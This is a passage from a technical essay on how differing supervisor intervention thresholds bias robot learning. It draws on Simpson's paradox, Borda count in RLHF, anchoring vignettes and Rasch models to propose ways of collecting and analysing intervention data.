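The reversal doesn't depend on hard thresholds. With a noise of 1 for both people, A stops X 84% of the time and Y 99.9% of the time, while B stops X 0.1% of the time and Y 16%. Each supervisor stops Y more often than X, yet the pooled rates are 76% for X and 33% for Y. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If both people had watched each behaviour equally often, the pooled rates would have been 42% for X and 58% for Y, which is the correct order.

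Ordinary staffing decisions could produce such a schedule. A company might assign its most cautious supervisors to a new policy and switch to more relaxed ones once the policy has a good record. The intervention rate would then fall even if the policy never improved.

### Whose tolerance wins

Exposure can be perfectly balanced and still leave open whose threshold the robot ends up with. Suppose a robot has to pass a person in a corridor. It can leave a gap of 5, 10, 20 or 40 cm, and a wider gap takes longer. Three supervisors step in when the gap is below 8, 15 and 30 cm respectively. Training picks the gap with the lowest total:

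total = time in seconds + penalty × pooled intervention rate

Each supervisor contributes a third of the data for every gap.

| Gap | Time | Share who step in | Total, penalty 2 | Total, penalty 9 | Total, penalty 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10 s | 3/3 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| 10 cm | 11 s | 2/3 | 11 + 1.3 = 12.3 | 11 + 6 = 17 | 11 + 20 = 31 |
| 20 cm | 13 s | 1/3 | 13 + 0.7 = 13.7 | 13 + 3 = 16 | 13 + 10 = 23 |
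| 40 cm | 18 s | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

A penalty of 2 selects 5 cm, which all three supervisors would stop. A penalty of 9 selects 20 cm, which only the strictest would stop, and a penalty of 30 selects 40 cm, which none of them would stop. The choice changes at penalties of 3, 6 and 15. An engineer who sets the penalty therefore also decides whose tolerance counts, perhaps without realising it.

The amount of data each supervisor supplies matters in the same way, for example when the penalty stays at 9 but one supervisor supplies 60% of the runs for each gap and the other two supply 20% each.

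| Gap | Strictest supplies 60% | Most lenient supplies 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 | 10 + 9 × 1 = 19 |
| 10 cm | 11 + 9 × 0.8 = 18.2 | 11 + 9 × 0.4 = 14.6 |
| 20 cm | 13 + 9 × 0.6 = 18.4 | 13 + 9 × 0.2 = 14.8 |
| 40 cm | 18 + 9 × 0 = 18 | 18 + 9 × 0 = 18 |

The robot now leaves 40 cm if the strictest supervisor worked the most shifts and 10 cm if the most lenient one did, even though no supervisor has changed their mind about what is too close. When the strictest supplies 60% of the data, no value of the penalty makes 20 cm the best choice, because the best choice jumps from 10 cm to 40 cm at a penalty of 8.75.

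If training rewards nothing except avoiding interventions, very little data from the strictest supervisor can determine what the robot learns. Pronovost and colleagues score each stop as −1, so with pooled data the expected reward is minus the pooled intervention rate. Only 40 cm has a rate of zero, even if the strictest supervisor watches just 1% of the runs. In effect, every supervisor has a veto, although a robot may take a long time to learn from a penalty that rare. This is no longer true when no behaviour satisfies everyone. If another supervisor stops any pass that takes longer than 15 seconds, either that person or the strictest one will stop the robot whatever it does, and it will learn to satisfy whichever of them supplied more data.

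Methods that copy corrections weight supervisors in yet another way. If the three supervisors each watch the four gaps equally often, the most lenient stops one pass in four, the next two and the strictest three. The strictest therefore supplies half of the corrections after doing a third of the watching. That share would be higher if the strictest supervisor's takeovers were longer than the others'.

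One way to limit this effect is to use interventions only at the start. *Learning from Fleet Experience* does this in its first stage. In the second, robots imitate segments of the fleet's own successful runs, while operators reset the scene and label each run a success or failure. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The number of corrections each operator made no longer matters in the second stage, but the robots still start from a policy that the interventions shaped. Operators could also differ in what they accept as a success, so the labelling instructions become more important.

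### People who never step in

A supervisor who never intervenes can be missing from the data. Guo and colleagues left out CowCorpus's hands-off users when they trained models to predict interventions. This is reasonable for studying when people intervene, but it makes intervention look more common than it was. The processed data contain 1,498 steps, compared with 2,748 agent steps in the full collection, and about one processed step in eight has an intervention. If the hands-off users accounted for all the missing steps, including them would lower the rate to about one in fifteen, but other filtering may explain part of the difference.

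The best general model predicted an intervention at about 16 of the 251 test steps, and about half of those predictions were correct. An agent that asked for help at that rate would interrupt hands-off users in roughly two of every five tasks, although these users had let all 20 of their tasks run without intervening.

People who seldom intervene can lose influence too. The takeover group provided only 11 interventions, and a model trained on hands-on users predicted those interventions better than a model trained on the takeover group itself. Guo and colleagues suggest that users who give little feedback could benefit from models trained on people who intervene often. This may improve predictions, though 11 interventions are little evidence, but it also replaces one group's standards with another's.

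If a share s of the corridor robot's supervisors are silent, meaning they never step in at any gap, including them multiplies every pooled intervention rate by 1 − s. This keeps the ranking by intervention rate the same but weakens the penalty. Suppose three silent supervisors join the original three, and all six supply equal shares. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 4.5, and the robot leaves 10 cm. If the silent supervisors are filtered out, it leaves 20 cm.

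Filtering can remove patient supervisors as well as silent ones. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm. It kept only runs in which the correction came during the first 90% of the robot's planned path, because the method needs enough motion before and after the correction. A supervisor who usually waited until the last moment would contribute little to such a dataset.

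### A voting rule nobody chose

Developers of language models also pool judgements from people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer from those choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the choices depend on something the model doesn't receive, such as who is judging. Standard training fits scores r so that

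P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The fitted scores provably rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being preferred to the others. The developers only meant to estimate how good each option is, but their training method also settles disagreements between supervisors by this rule.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that options that win more often on average get higher scores. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so a higher actual win rate requires a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly drawn pairs and a model that can give every option any score.

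*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. A colour scores a point each time a person prefers it to another colour, so red gets 7, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. Adding an option that is nobody's favourite changes the winner, so the result depends on which options the developers include.

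*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) points out that RLHF without regularisation always selects the option with the highest Borda count, even if its lead is narrow.

The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the grant information has a low Borda count, although it would help a minority a great deal and barely inconvenience the rest.

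### How far the result applies to interventions

Differences in tolerance alone don't cause this problem. Under the threshold model, a strict and a lenient supervisor assign the same cost to each behaviour. They would agree on which of two passes was worse, so a voting rule would have no disagreement to settle.

Approval voting is a closer comparison, because a supervisor who decides whether to intervene judges one behaviour against a personal standard. In approval voting, people mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. A supervisor who lets a pass continue has roughly approved it. If every supervisor watches every behaviour, the behaviour with the lowest pooled intervention rate has the most approvals. This may not hold when exposure is unequal, because a different mix of supervisors then judges each behaviour.

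Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the corridor example, the strictest supervisor already stops every pass that the other two stop, plus one more. That supervisor can gain influence by volunteering for more shifts, but not by exaggerating.

The Borda result becomes more relevant when supervisors rank behaviours differently and a training method turns their interventions into comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald do this by treating the path a person chose as better than the one the robot had planned. Suppose each corridor supervisor likes the fastest pass that respects their limit, prefers any acceptable pass to an unacceptable one, and corrects the robot to their favourite. Their full rankings, from best to worst, are:

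- most lenient: 10, 20, 40, 5 cm;
- middle: 20, 40, 10, 5 cm;
- strictest: 40, 20, 10, 5 cm.

Asking all three to compare every pair gives a different winner from using only the pairs that their interventions produce.

| Gap | Wins when all three compare every pair | Record in pairs from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0 of 9 | 0 wins, 3 losses |
| 10 cm | 5 of 9 | 1 win, 2 losses |
| 20 cm | 7 of 9 | 2 wins, 1 loss |
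| 40 cm | 6 of 9 | 3 wins, 0 losses |

Borda count selects a 20 cm gap, but the scores fitted to intervention pairs favour 40 cm because the wider gap is preferred in every pair. The most lenient supervisor prefers 10 cm to 40 cm but never stops a 40 cm pass, so no pair records that preference. Given enough data, the fitted scores follow the strictest supervisor's standard, even if that supervisor supplies only a small share of the data.

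Wang and Fitzgerald used their scores to infer the person's goal and to forecast when a correction would come, not to control a robot. They also built comparisons from the motion before each correction. Most of their methods worked about as well on new people as on a random split of the data. This is encouraging for a task where people broadly agree on the goal, but it is little evidence of how similar their thresholds are. Neither test gave the models the supervisor's identity, so they could not learn a personal threshold that would fail on someone new.

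### Extensions and answers

Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility (how much users value what they get) can be lost by ignoring differences between users. They assume that each user chooses according to their own utilities, with β describing how consistently they do so. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility is at least about β times the average utility under Borda count, a voting rule, and at most on the order of β² times. When training must also stay close to a prior policy, the loss can grow exponentially with β, and it has no upper limit if the two options in a pair are not drawn independently. The options in comparisons built from interventions are not independent, because the correction starts where the robot's own path was stopped. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be much smaller.

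A limited reward model can even rank two options in the opposite order from every judge. An earlier proof showed this for models that add up weighted features, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that it can also happen with more flexible models, including simple neural networks of limited size. The model has to fit all comparisons with one set of parameters, so common comparisons, or those between very different options, can outweigh a rare one on which everyone agrees.

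Hollender and Kraiczy also found that, in an idealised setting, the weighted-feature model does respect unanimous judgements if the differences between the compared options are equal in size and spread evenly over all directions. Intervention logs are unlikely to meet this condition by chance, because the robot's policy determines which situations arise.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a more reassuring finding by Xiao and colleagues (2025), that RLHF respects the majority on each pair if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Intervention data often have one judge per situation too. But if only one person judged a pair, the majority is presumably just that person's opinion, so the result offers little protection to a supervisor who would have judged it differently.

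Developers can also take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. Blue then beats red in the colour example. A similar vote on each gap in the corridor would mark 5 and 10 cm as unacceptable and the other two as acceptable. Any penalty above 3 would then select 20 cm, so the exact penalty would matter much less. But a majority vote requires several people to judge the same behaviour.

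Knowing which judgements came from the same person also helps. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that one comparison per person can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views, but two can under certain conditions. Similarly, a pooled intervention rate of 50% on a clip could mean that everyone is undecided, or that half the team always steps in and the other half never does. If each person watches the clip twice and decides afresh each time, about 25% of an undecided team will step in both times, compared with 50% of a divided one.

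## Collecting interventions so that people can be compared

In an ordinary intervention log, each run usually has one supervisor, who watches it once. A company that wants to compare its supervisors has to arrange, before it collects the data, for several of them to watch the same runs and to watch them more than once.

### Record what each supervisor faced

The log should identify the supervisor, by a code if necessary, and the version of the policy. It should also include everything the supervisor watched without intervening. Someone who stopped five runs out of ten intervened ten times as often as someone who stopped five out of a hundred, but a list of interventions contains five entries for each.

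Supervisors can only react to what they see. If the jar was outside the camera's view, or the supervisor was busy with another robot, the fact that they didn't intervene isn't evidence of leniency. The log should therefore include the camera views, any warnings, the video delay and the other robots the supervisor was watching.

The threshold c/w depends on the burden of stepping in, c, so the company should give everyone the same controls and the same instructions about lost time. Where it can't, the log should record the differences. Most of this information takes little space to store. But it is also a detailed record of how attentively each employee works, and people who expect their employer to judge them on it may step in sooner than usual.

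### Assign runs at random

When supervisors choose their own shifts or tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of their thresholds from the effect of the situations they choose. The strict and lenient supervisors both stepped in during 24% of runs because the strict one watched a better robot. If a computer instead gave each of them an equal, random share of both robots' runs, each could expect 29% of runs to be dangerous. The strict supervisor would then step in during about 40% of runs and the lenient one during about 15%.

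This equalises exposure only on average. With 60 runs each, the share of dangerous runs typically varies by about six percentage points between people. Giving everyone the same number of runs from each robot, task and time of day removes some of that variation. Everyone must also supervise the same version of the policy, so the company has to delay updates while it collects the data. An easier option is to assign runs at random among the people already on a shift, but this doesn't make day and night supervisors comparable.

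When people have judged different items, researchers can sometimes correct for the difference afterwards. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that some annotators gave unusually high or low ratings on average, which could reflect either their standards or the images they were given. After the researchers adjusted each rating by the average for that image, fewer annotators looked extreme, though a few still did. This correction needs several ratings of each image, but a live run usually has only one supervisor.

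### Show everyone the same replay clips

Replay clips provide the missing overlap. Suppose the company prepares 12 clips with shared costs of 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to 3. With noise of 0.5, the strict supervisor (θ = 1) will stop about 8.5 of them on average and the lenient one (θ = 2) about 4.5. The clips are spaced 0.25 apart in cost, so the gap of four clips corresponds to the difference of 1 between the supervisors' thresholds.

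The clips also help to interpret live runs that only one person watched. If they show that one supervisor is more lenient than another, a robot that the lenient supervisor stopped was probably behaving worse than a different robot that the strict one stopped. Two people can also be compared through a third. If A and B share one set of clips, and B and C share another, the difference between A and C is the sum of the two differences. This indirect comparison is less precise, with a standard error of about 0.42 if each direct comparison has a standard error of 0.3.

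The clips should come from runs in which nobody intervened, perhaps in a simulator. A recording of a supervised run shows the robot's own behaviour only until someone takes over. If that person was strict, the clip will end before a lenient viewer would have acted.

Recorded clips may also change how people behave. Nothing breaks if they don't intervene, so harm matters less to them and their thresholds rise. But clicking a button takes less effort than taking over a real robot, which lowers their thresholds, and people who know they are being tested may watch more closely. The tunnel experiment used recorded runs, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* acknowledges that its simulator can't fully reproduce the uncertainties of fieldwork. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of research on hypothetical medical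 cases, found that many studies had not evaluated whether their cases were credible.

It would help if the clip interface used the normal controls. The company could also insert clips into remote supervisors' ordinary shifts without announcing each one, if the supervisors have agreed to this and no real robot needs their attention at the time.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a similar problem when people rate themselves with words such as "mild" or "a lot", which mean different things to different people. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed a solution called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and then rate several imaginary people, described in a few sentences, on the same scale. The descriptions are the same for everyone, so differences in these ratings show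 how each respondent uses the scale.

In one survey, King and colleagues asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from 1 (none) to 5 (unlimited). The imaginary people all lacked clean drinking water. Moses couldn't vote and suffered in silence, while Imelda was collecting signatures for a petition. Suppose two respondents gave these ratings:

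| | Moses | Imelda | Self | Position of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Between Moses and Imelda |
| Respondent 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Above Imelda |

Respondent 1 reports having more say than respondent 2, but respondent 2 has more when both are compared with the same two people. The researchers then analyse each respondent's position relative to those two people instead of the original ratings.

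The survey covered 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. Chinese respondents reported having more say in politics than Mexican respondents did, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election. Adjusting the answers using the vignettes reversed the result, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses, a character in one of the vignettes.

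King and colleagues also tested the method on eyesight, which they could measure directly. People in China and Slovakia reported similar difficulty seeing, but an eye chart showed that the Chinese respondents had worse vision on average. After adjustment, the survey answers showed this too. The comparison supports the direction of the correction but not its exact size, because the survey and the eye chart used different scales.

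The method depends on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands each case as describing the same level of the thing being measured. The second, response consistency, is that each person applies the same standards to the imaginary people as to themselves.

### What later tests found

Later tests have cast doubt on the first assumption in particular, that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. If it holds, the perceived distance between any two vignettes should be the same in every group. Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues (2015), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, tested this with 52,388 people in ten countries. The distances differed between countries in all eight areas of health, often by one or more standard deviations for pain. One pain vignette mentioned heavy computer use, which may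 have meant different things in different economies. There was more support for response consistency. For eyesight and mobility, people mostly judged the vignettes by the same standards they applied to themselves.

Other results were less favourable. *Slipping Anchor?* (2011) rejected both assumptions for older English people's ratings of their physical and cognitive abilities. Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, found that both failed between countries in Africa and Asia, although people within some of the countries understood the cases the same way. A team with the same training and the same robot might do so too, but would still need to check.

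Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, compared written cases with images. People rated the images in about half the time and were more likely to put them in the intended order, but racial and ethnic groups still perceived the images differently. Adjusting the answers nevertheless made a statistical model of overall health fit better, so an imperfect correction may be better than none.

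### Using clips as vignettes

Replay clips could serve as vignettes for supervisors, with live interventions replacing the self-ratings. The survey research doesn't show that this proposal would work, and both assumptions would have to hold in a new form.

Supervisors would have to agree on how bad the robot's behavior in each clip is. To check this, the company could ask them how likely the robot is to cause damage and how serious the damage would be, separately from asking whether they would step in. It could also look for reversals, where one person repeatedly stops a fast movement but allows a close one, and another does the opposite. These two people probably disagree about what is harmful, not just about how much harm to accept.

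Supervisors may also judge a type of failure less consistently if they have never seen it. In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* (Topp, Heesen and colleagues, 2020), people rating descriptions of patients were less likely to use the scale consistently for problems they had never had themselves. Supervisors should therefore see an example of each type of failure during practice.

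Supervisors would also have to use the same threshold for clips as for live robots. In *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*, people described and rated their own health, and in a later interview they rated vignettes that were in fact descriptions of themselves. A company could similarly show supervisors clips of their own earlier runs without saying so. A supervisor who often lets these clips play to the point where they took over live, without acting, is probably more lenient with clips.

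A change that shifts everyone's threshold by the same amount doesn't affect comparisons between people. If clips raise two supervisors' thresholds by 0.5, from 1 and 2 to 1.5 and 2.5, the difference is still 1. But if only the stricter supervisor's threshold rises, from 1 to 1.5, the difference falls to 0.5.

King and colleagues could save money by showing the vignettes to only a random sample of respondents. That works for comparing groups, because their statistical model predicts thresholds from characteristics such as country and age. But it wouldn't provide a threshold for each supervisor, so everyone on the team has to watch some clips. The company can save time by choosing clips that separate strict supervisors from lenient ones. At a cost of 1.5, the strict supervisor steps in 84% of the time and the lenient one 16%. At a cost of 3, both nearly always step in, so that clip would do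 little to distinguish them.

### Ask why and how late

After each intervention, the supervisor should say what prompted it and whether it was early, timely or late. Participants in the tunnel experiment answered these questions after every run. One novice thought they could have acted sooner when the robot stopped moving, while an experienced operator thought the robot might have corrected itself if they had waited longer. Answers like these help distinguish hesitation from tolerance of error. The company should also ask about some runs without an intervention, since a supervisor may have noticed a fault and accepted it.

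Zhu and colleagues asked human experts to rate how late each intervention was, using four broad levels. They then replaced these ratings with the level of delay they had asked the expert to aim for. On the simulated motorway, this reduced the trained car's average distance from 928 to 706 units and raised the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road from 34% to 58%. Asking the experts was therefore useful, even though people can't judge their own delays exactly.

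Zhu and colleagues note that the questions can be asked after all the data have been collected. This avoids interrupting the work, but people may forget their reasons, and those who know that the robot crashed may think they intervened later than they thought at the time. A brief question after each run and a longer review of a few recordings would be a reasonable compromise.

Supervisors' confidence in their interventions is a poor substitute for measured skill. In the tunnel experiment, novices' interventions didn't help the robot explore further, but novices rated their confidence in them at 7.0 out of 10 on average. That was about the same as experienced operators (6.8) and well above intermediates (4.2). Only 19 of the 27 participants gave these ratings, so the averages are uncertain.

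### Repeat the clips over time

The company should show the common clips more than once, because a person's judgement of the same case varies over time. Topp and colleagues asked 93 patients to rate the same 16 imaginary patients twice, three to six months apart. Average ratings changed significantly for only three cases, but individual ratings fluctuated widely. The intraclass correlation, which here measures the share of variation due to lasting differences between people, ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, so almost half the variation was temporary even for the most stable case.

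*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends repeating items to check whether the people who provide training data for language models answer consistently. For yes-or-no choices, it counts any change of answer as inconsistent and looks at the overall rate. But some changes are normal even when a supervisor's threshold is constant. With a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.5, the strict supervisor would change their answer on about two of the 12 clips between viewings, mostly on clips near the threshold.

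Thresholds may also change over time. Zhu and colleagues assumed that experts become more trusting and less attentive as a policy improves, and built this into their data collection. Repeating the clips would test that assumption. If everyone stops fewer clips after a successful month, growing trust is a plausible explanation, but if only one person does, the company should look for a reason specific to that person. A short clip session may miss lapses of attention late in a long shift, which is another reason to insert some clips into ordinary work.

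Discussion can also change people's standards. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters first scored the same five recordings separately, then met to agree on how to interpret the rating guide. They rated the main set in different random orders, so that tiredness wouldn't affect the same recordings for everyone. A company that wants to know how its supervisors differ should likewise have them finish the first round of clips before they meet to discuss standards.

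### A plan for six supervisors

The following eight-week plan puts these steps together. It is an illustration, and a pilot might show that the team needs different numbers.

| Material | Who watches it | When | Viewings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 common clips | All six | Twice in each of weeks 1, 4 and 8, on different days | 72 |
| 30 paired clips | Two people each | 15 clips in week 4 and 15 in week 8 | 10 |
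| 24 clips of earlier live runs | The person who supervised the run | Week 8 | 4 |
| 360 live runs | One person each, assigned at random | 20 per person in each of weeks 1, 4 and 8 | 60 |

The common clips measure thresholds and how they change. The paired clips come from the newest version of the policy and cover faults that the common clips lack. Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair shares two of these clips. Each person's earlier runs test whether they treat recordings the way they treat live robots. The company keeps the policy fixed during each of the three measurement weeks and can update it between them.

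At a minute per clip, including the questions, each supervisor spends 86 minutes on clips over the eight weeks, or less than nine hours for the whole team. The live runs are part of the supervisors' ordinary work, although assigning them at random takes some planning.

With noise of 0.5, the number of common clips a person stops varies by about one from viewing to viewing. Averaging the two viewings in a week reduces this to about three-quarters of a clip. A difference of more than two clips between two people, or between two weeks for the same person, is therefore unlikely to be chance. Two clips correspond to half a unit of shared cost. But with 15 pairs of supervisors, one difference that large could easily occur by chance, so the company should check whether it appears again in the next round.

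These calculations assume that people decide anew each time they see a clip. Someone who remembers a clip may repeat their earlier answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Shuffling the order and mixing in the paired clips should help, as would showing a mirror image of the clip where left and right don't matter. If time is short, the company could drop the second viewing in week 4, but it should keep both viewings in week 1, because without them it can't tell a later change in someone's threshold from ordinary noise.

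## Estimating thresholds and shared costs, and testing the result

Once several supervisors have watched the same replay clips, the company can work out how much of each intervention rate comes from the clip and how much from the person. The Rasch model is the simplest model that can separate shared costs from thresholds. In exams, it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, both of which affect the pupil's marks.

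### The Rasch model by hand

For supervisors, the model is

log-odds of stepping in = L − θ

The odds are the chance of stepping in divided by the chance of not stepping in, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1, 88% has 2 and 95% has 3. Chances below 50% have negative log-odds, such as −1 for 27%.

This gives an S-shaped curve very close to Φ, but with the same noise σ for every supervisor. One unit of log-odds is about 0.6σ. The strict and lenient supervisors of the robot arm, whose thresholds differ by 2σ, would be about 3.4 units apart on this scale.

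Suppose supervisors A and B have watched clips 1 and 2 many times, and only B has watched clip 3. The table shows how often each stepped in, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Supervisor | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% (1) | 88% (2) | – |
| B | 27% (−1) | 50% (0) | 73% (1) |

A's and B's log-odds both rise by 1 from clip 1 to clip 2, so both people's responses imply that clip 2 is worse by 1. On each of these clips, B's log-odds are 2 lower than A's, so B's threshold is 2 higher. If we set A's threshold to 0, B's is 2 and the clips have costs of 1, 2 and 3.

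Clip 3 is the worst of the three, although B's rate of 73% for it is lower than A's 88% for clip 2. The model also predicts that A would step in on clip 3 95% of the time, because the log-odds are 3 − 0 = 3.

We can compare the costs of clips 1 and 2 without estimating anyone's threshold by using only the occasions when a supervisor watches both clips and stops just one. When A watches both, the chance of stopping only clip 2 is 0.88 × 0.27 = 0.24, and the chance of stopping only clip 1 is 0.73 × 0.12 = 0.09. The first chance is 2.7 times the second. For B the chances are 0.365 and 0.135, and the ratio is again 2.7. The ratio is the same for both supervisors because the threshold cancels out, and its natural logarithm, 1, is the difference in cost between the clips.

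Rasch considered this property essential to measurement. *Invariance of Comparisons* (2023) quotes his 1961 requirement that a comparison between two stimuli should not depend on which people took part, and that a comparison between two people should not depend on which stimuli they saw.

Real percentages will be noisier. Even if A saw each clip 100 times, A's estimated gap between clips 1 and 2 would have a standard error of about 0.4. Nobody will watch a clip that many times, so in practice a company would show many clips a few times each and estimate all the costs and thresholds together. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the recorded responses most probable. At the best fit, the expected number of interventions equals the actual number for every supervisor and every clip.

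### What the data can't settle

Adding the same number to every cost and threshold leaves every prediction unchanged. If A's threshold were 10, B's 12 and the clips' costs 11, 12 and 13, the percentages in the table would be the same. The data show that A is stricter than B by 2, but not whether A is too strict or B too lenient. *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model* (2009) states that, in the Rasch model, this shift is the only thing the responses leave undetermined. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (Peng, Qu and colleagues, 2025) fixes the shift by convention, setting either one value or the sum of all the values to zero.

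The unit is also a convention, because the Rasch model fixes the amount of noise. If everyone became half as noisy while their thresholds stayed the same, all the differences in log-odds would double. A difference of 2 therefore means two people's thresholds are far apart compared with how much each person wavers, but it doesn't measure the gap in broken jars or injuries.

If the clips supervisors watch don't overlap, we can't even tell who is stricter. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* (Linacre, 2013) gives an example with four people and four test questions. Suppose supervisors A and B watch clips 1 and 2, while C and D watch clips 3 and 4, and each person stops one clip. All four look equally strict, but if clips 3 and 4 were much worse than clips 1 and 2, C and D would be more lenient.

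When data are unconnected, the rating-analysis program Facets still reports an answer, but it is only one of infinitely many equally likely solutions, according to Winsteps' help page *Subset connectedness*. An ordinary intervention log is an extreme case of unconnected data, because nothing in it links one supervisor's runs to another's.

The team can check for overlap by drawing a line between each supervisor and every clip they watched. It should be possible to get from any supervisor to any other by following these lines. Supervisors don't all have to watch every clip. Peng and colleagues prove that, when there are many people and questions and the questions are assigned at random, estimates can be accurate even if each person answers only a small share. The sparsest design in their simulations would give each of 1,000 people about 14 of 1,000 questions. In a small team, each supervisor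 needs to watch a larger share of the clips, and someone should check that the team is following the plan. Linacre describes pairs of exam raters who are supposed to change partners but don't, which can split the data into unconnected groups without anyone noticing until the analysis.

Two other patterns prevent the model from giving a finite answer. The best-fitting threshold is infinitely low for a supervisor who steps in on every clip and infinitely high for one who never steps in, as would happen with the hands-off users of the web agent. The model also fails if everyone is perfectly consistent. Suppose one supervisor stops all four clips, another stops the worst three, another the worst two and the last only the worst. The order of the clips is clear, but the distances between them could be anything because no one ever wavers between two clips.

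This can be hard to spot. Linacre took ten years to notice it in an Olympic figure-skating dataset, although the software needed more than 700 rounds of calculation instead of the usual 20 or so. Every score for the top five performances was 5.8 or 5.9 out of 6, and no other performance received more than 5.8. The data show that these five were the best, but not by how much. A company should therefore include clips close enough in cost that its supervisors waver between them.

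### Testing whether costs are shared

The model assumes that everyone agrees about how much worse one clip is than another. We can test this by comparing the gaps. Suppose two more supervisors watch the clips:

| Supervisor | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 88% | 1 |
| B | 27% | 50% | 1 |
| C | 50% | 27% | −1 |
| D | 27% | 73% | 2 |

C considers clip 1 worse than clip 2, so no single threshold on the shared cost can explain C's responses. C may object more to fast movements, for example, while the others object more to close ones.

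D agrees with A and B about the order but has a gap twice as large. D may think clip 1 is milder than the others do, or may react more sharply to any difference in cost. If D reacts more sharply, all of D's gaps should be doubled and D should step in on 95% of showings of clip 3, compared with 88% if D disagrees only about clip 1. These percentages are close, so it would be better to use many clips than to rely on one.

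Some differences in gaps will arise by chance. If each person sees each clip 100 times, the difference between A's gap and B's has a standard error of about 0.5, so a difference of less than 1 would be weak evidence of disagreement. Grouping clips by type of fault makes the test more powerful. The company can add a term to the model for each pair of supervisor and fault type, then check whether these terms differ from zero by more than chance would explain.

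Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used this test on nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. The models answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it insulted or dehumanised someone. The researchers fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at values estimated from human raters, then looked for pairings of a model and a question that a single threshold for that model could not explain. They found 30 significant pairings out of 90, when chance would produce about nine at most.

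They also tested whether each model's threshold depended on the group that a comment targeted. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant, and all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall thresholds predicted. These results show that a rater can have a stable overall threshold and still judge some kinds of material differently. The raters were all language models, however, so we can't infer how often human supervisors would fail the test.

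Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition of treating poor fit as information about the questions or the raters, rather than changing the model until it fits. If supervisors disagree about fast movements, the company might discover that the camera angle hides how close the arm is to a person. But if the disagreement is about values, better clips won't remove it, so the company would have to estimate separate costs for speed and closeness, or decide whose view of them to use.

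*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It assumes that each rater's perception of severity rises with the true severity, but the rate can differ between raters. The researchers measure whether a rater's higher scores go with a greater chance of a real violation, and whether the rater separates violations from acceptable material. For the true answer, they use either trained raters who follow guidelines or the crowd without the rater being tested.

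A company could similarly check whether each supervisor stops the clips that the rest of the team stops most often. This would identify someone like C without assuming equal gaps. However, it wouldn't measure the distances between thresholds, so it can't replace the Rasch model when the company wants to correct for them.

### Models of strict and lenient raters

Examiners who mark essays differ in strictness much as supervisors do. The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989, adds them to the formula:

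log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − τ_k

P_k is the probability that an examiner gives mark k. The four terms are the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion, the severity of the examiner and the extra difficulty of reaching mark k from the mark below. With only two possible marks and one criterion, this is essentially the model for supervisors. The longer version would be useful for a team that can do more than stop the robot, because it could treat doing nothing, slowing the robot and taking over as three ordered responses.

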